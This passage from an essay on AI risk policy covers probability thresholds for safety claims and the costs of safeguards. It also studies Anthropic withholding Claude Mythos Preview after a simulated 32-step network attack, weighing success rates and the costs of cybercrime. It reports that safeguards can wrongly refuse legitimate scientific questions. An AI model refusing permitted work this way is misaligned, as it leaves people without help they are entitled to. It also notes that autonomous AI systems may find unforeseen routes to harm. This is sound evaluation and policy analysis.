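The objection is weaker against what Barnett and Thiergart actually wrote, because they ask for assumptions that hold "with very high probability" rather than with certainty. They also think some of the assumptions could be justified for misuse by people, provided that evaluators get versions of the model without safety training. They are much less hopeful about systems that act on their own, which might find routes to harm that no evaluator had considered. But they don't say how high the probability must be, so a developer still could not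 know when it had done enough.

A developer can repair the rule by saying in advance what would satisfy it. For example, it could promise to keep its safeguards until a trial puts the 95% upper limit on novices' success rate below 10%, and to review the promise every six months. Critics could then dispute the number, and evaluators would know how large a trial to run. Without such a number, every new model is likely to end up in the same high-risk category, and officials will no longer be able to use the category to identify which models need the most attention.

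Precautions also have drawbacks that are easy to overlook. The METR essay points out that safeguards can refuse legitimate scientific questions, a problem that will grow as AI becomes more useful to scientists. It recommends building safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, partly so that developers have time to reduce these mistaken refusals. Recent filters for questions about weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waits for proof may have to choose between a long delay and releasing its model without safeguards.

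### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, claiming that the model was unusually good at hacking and that releasing it widely would be too dangerous. Outsiders can test the first claim, but the second is an opinion that depends on the model's abilities and also on who would use it, how well companies defend themselves and how much risk is acceptable.

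Critics such as Yann LeCun, who accuse AI companies of exaggerating dangers, had a reason to give Anthropic's own claims less weight. But their argument is about the company's motives, so it doesn't apply to a test run by someone else.

The UK AI Security Institute then tested Mythos on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, and the model completed it in six of ten attempts. If its true success rate were only 5%, the chance of six or more successes would have been about one in 360,000. Anyone who had said that the model could hardly ever carry out a long attack should have given up that view. The true rate is still very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88%.

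A security specialist could accept all this and still doubt that the model would succeed against a real company. Anterola and colleagues call the simulation the best public proxy for this kind of ability, but say it is not a direct estimate of how often real attacks would work. One reason is that every attempt uses the same fixed way into the network. A real intruder first has to get in, for example by tricking an employee or exploiting a flaw in the company's software. If each of those works 10% of the time, independently, the chance that at least one works is

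$$1 - (1 - 0.1)(1 - 0.1) = 19\%$$

Multiplying by 60% for the rest of the attack gives about 11%. If the company's security staff stop half of the remaining attempts, the attacker succeeds about 6% of the time.

These figures are invented, but they show how the sceptic and Anthropic could both be right. A 6% success rate is a tenth of the rate in the simulation and might reassure the managers of any one company, but a criminal group that attacked 100 companies would still expect to break into about six.

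Existing thresholds don't settle the matter either. OpenAI's "High" level covers models that remove bottlenecks by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", and OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 there. Mythos did better than GPT-5.5 in the simulation, so it would surely qualify too. Google DeepMind's threshold requires "additional expected harm at severe scale", which no simulation can measure. Anthropic had no threshold to apply. It had described the right level for cyberattacks as "not clear at present" in an earlier version of its policy, and it dropped the category in the February 2026 version.

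Nor could an official look up the answer in the *International AI Safety Report*, whose evidence ended before anyone outside Anthropic had tested Mythos.

Deciding how to release Mythos was easier than settling the dispute about the model. Suppose that general release would have raised the estimated $500 billion yearly cost of cybercrime by 1%, or $5 billion, and that limiting access to selected organisations would have cut the added harm by 90%. Limited access would then have prevented $4.5 billion of harm a year, making it worthwhile even if it cost Anthropic and its would-be customers $1 billion a year. At that cost, it would still have been worthwhile unless the true increase in cybercrime costs was below about 0.2%.

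The choice of baseline can reverse this. If the official starts from the $16.6 billion in losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2024, a 1% increase is only $166 million, and limited access would not have been worth $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI's figure as a lower bound because many victims never report their losses, so the larger baseline is probably the better guide. Neither calculation includes the attacks that defenders could have prevented with wider access to the model, and nobody had a good estimate of those.

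On this evidence Anthropic's caution was reasonable, but an official could not have been confident that Mythos would defeat a well-defended company. The institute could test this by letting the model look for its own way into a network while a professional security team tries to stop it. Before the test, the official should ask both Anthropic and the sceptics what success rate would change their minds.
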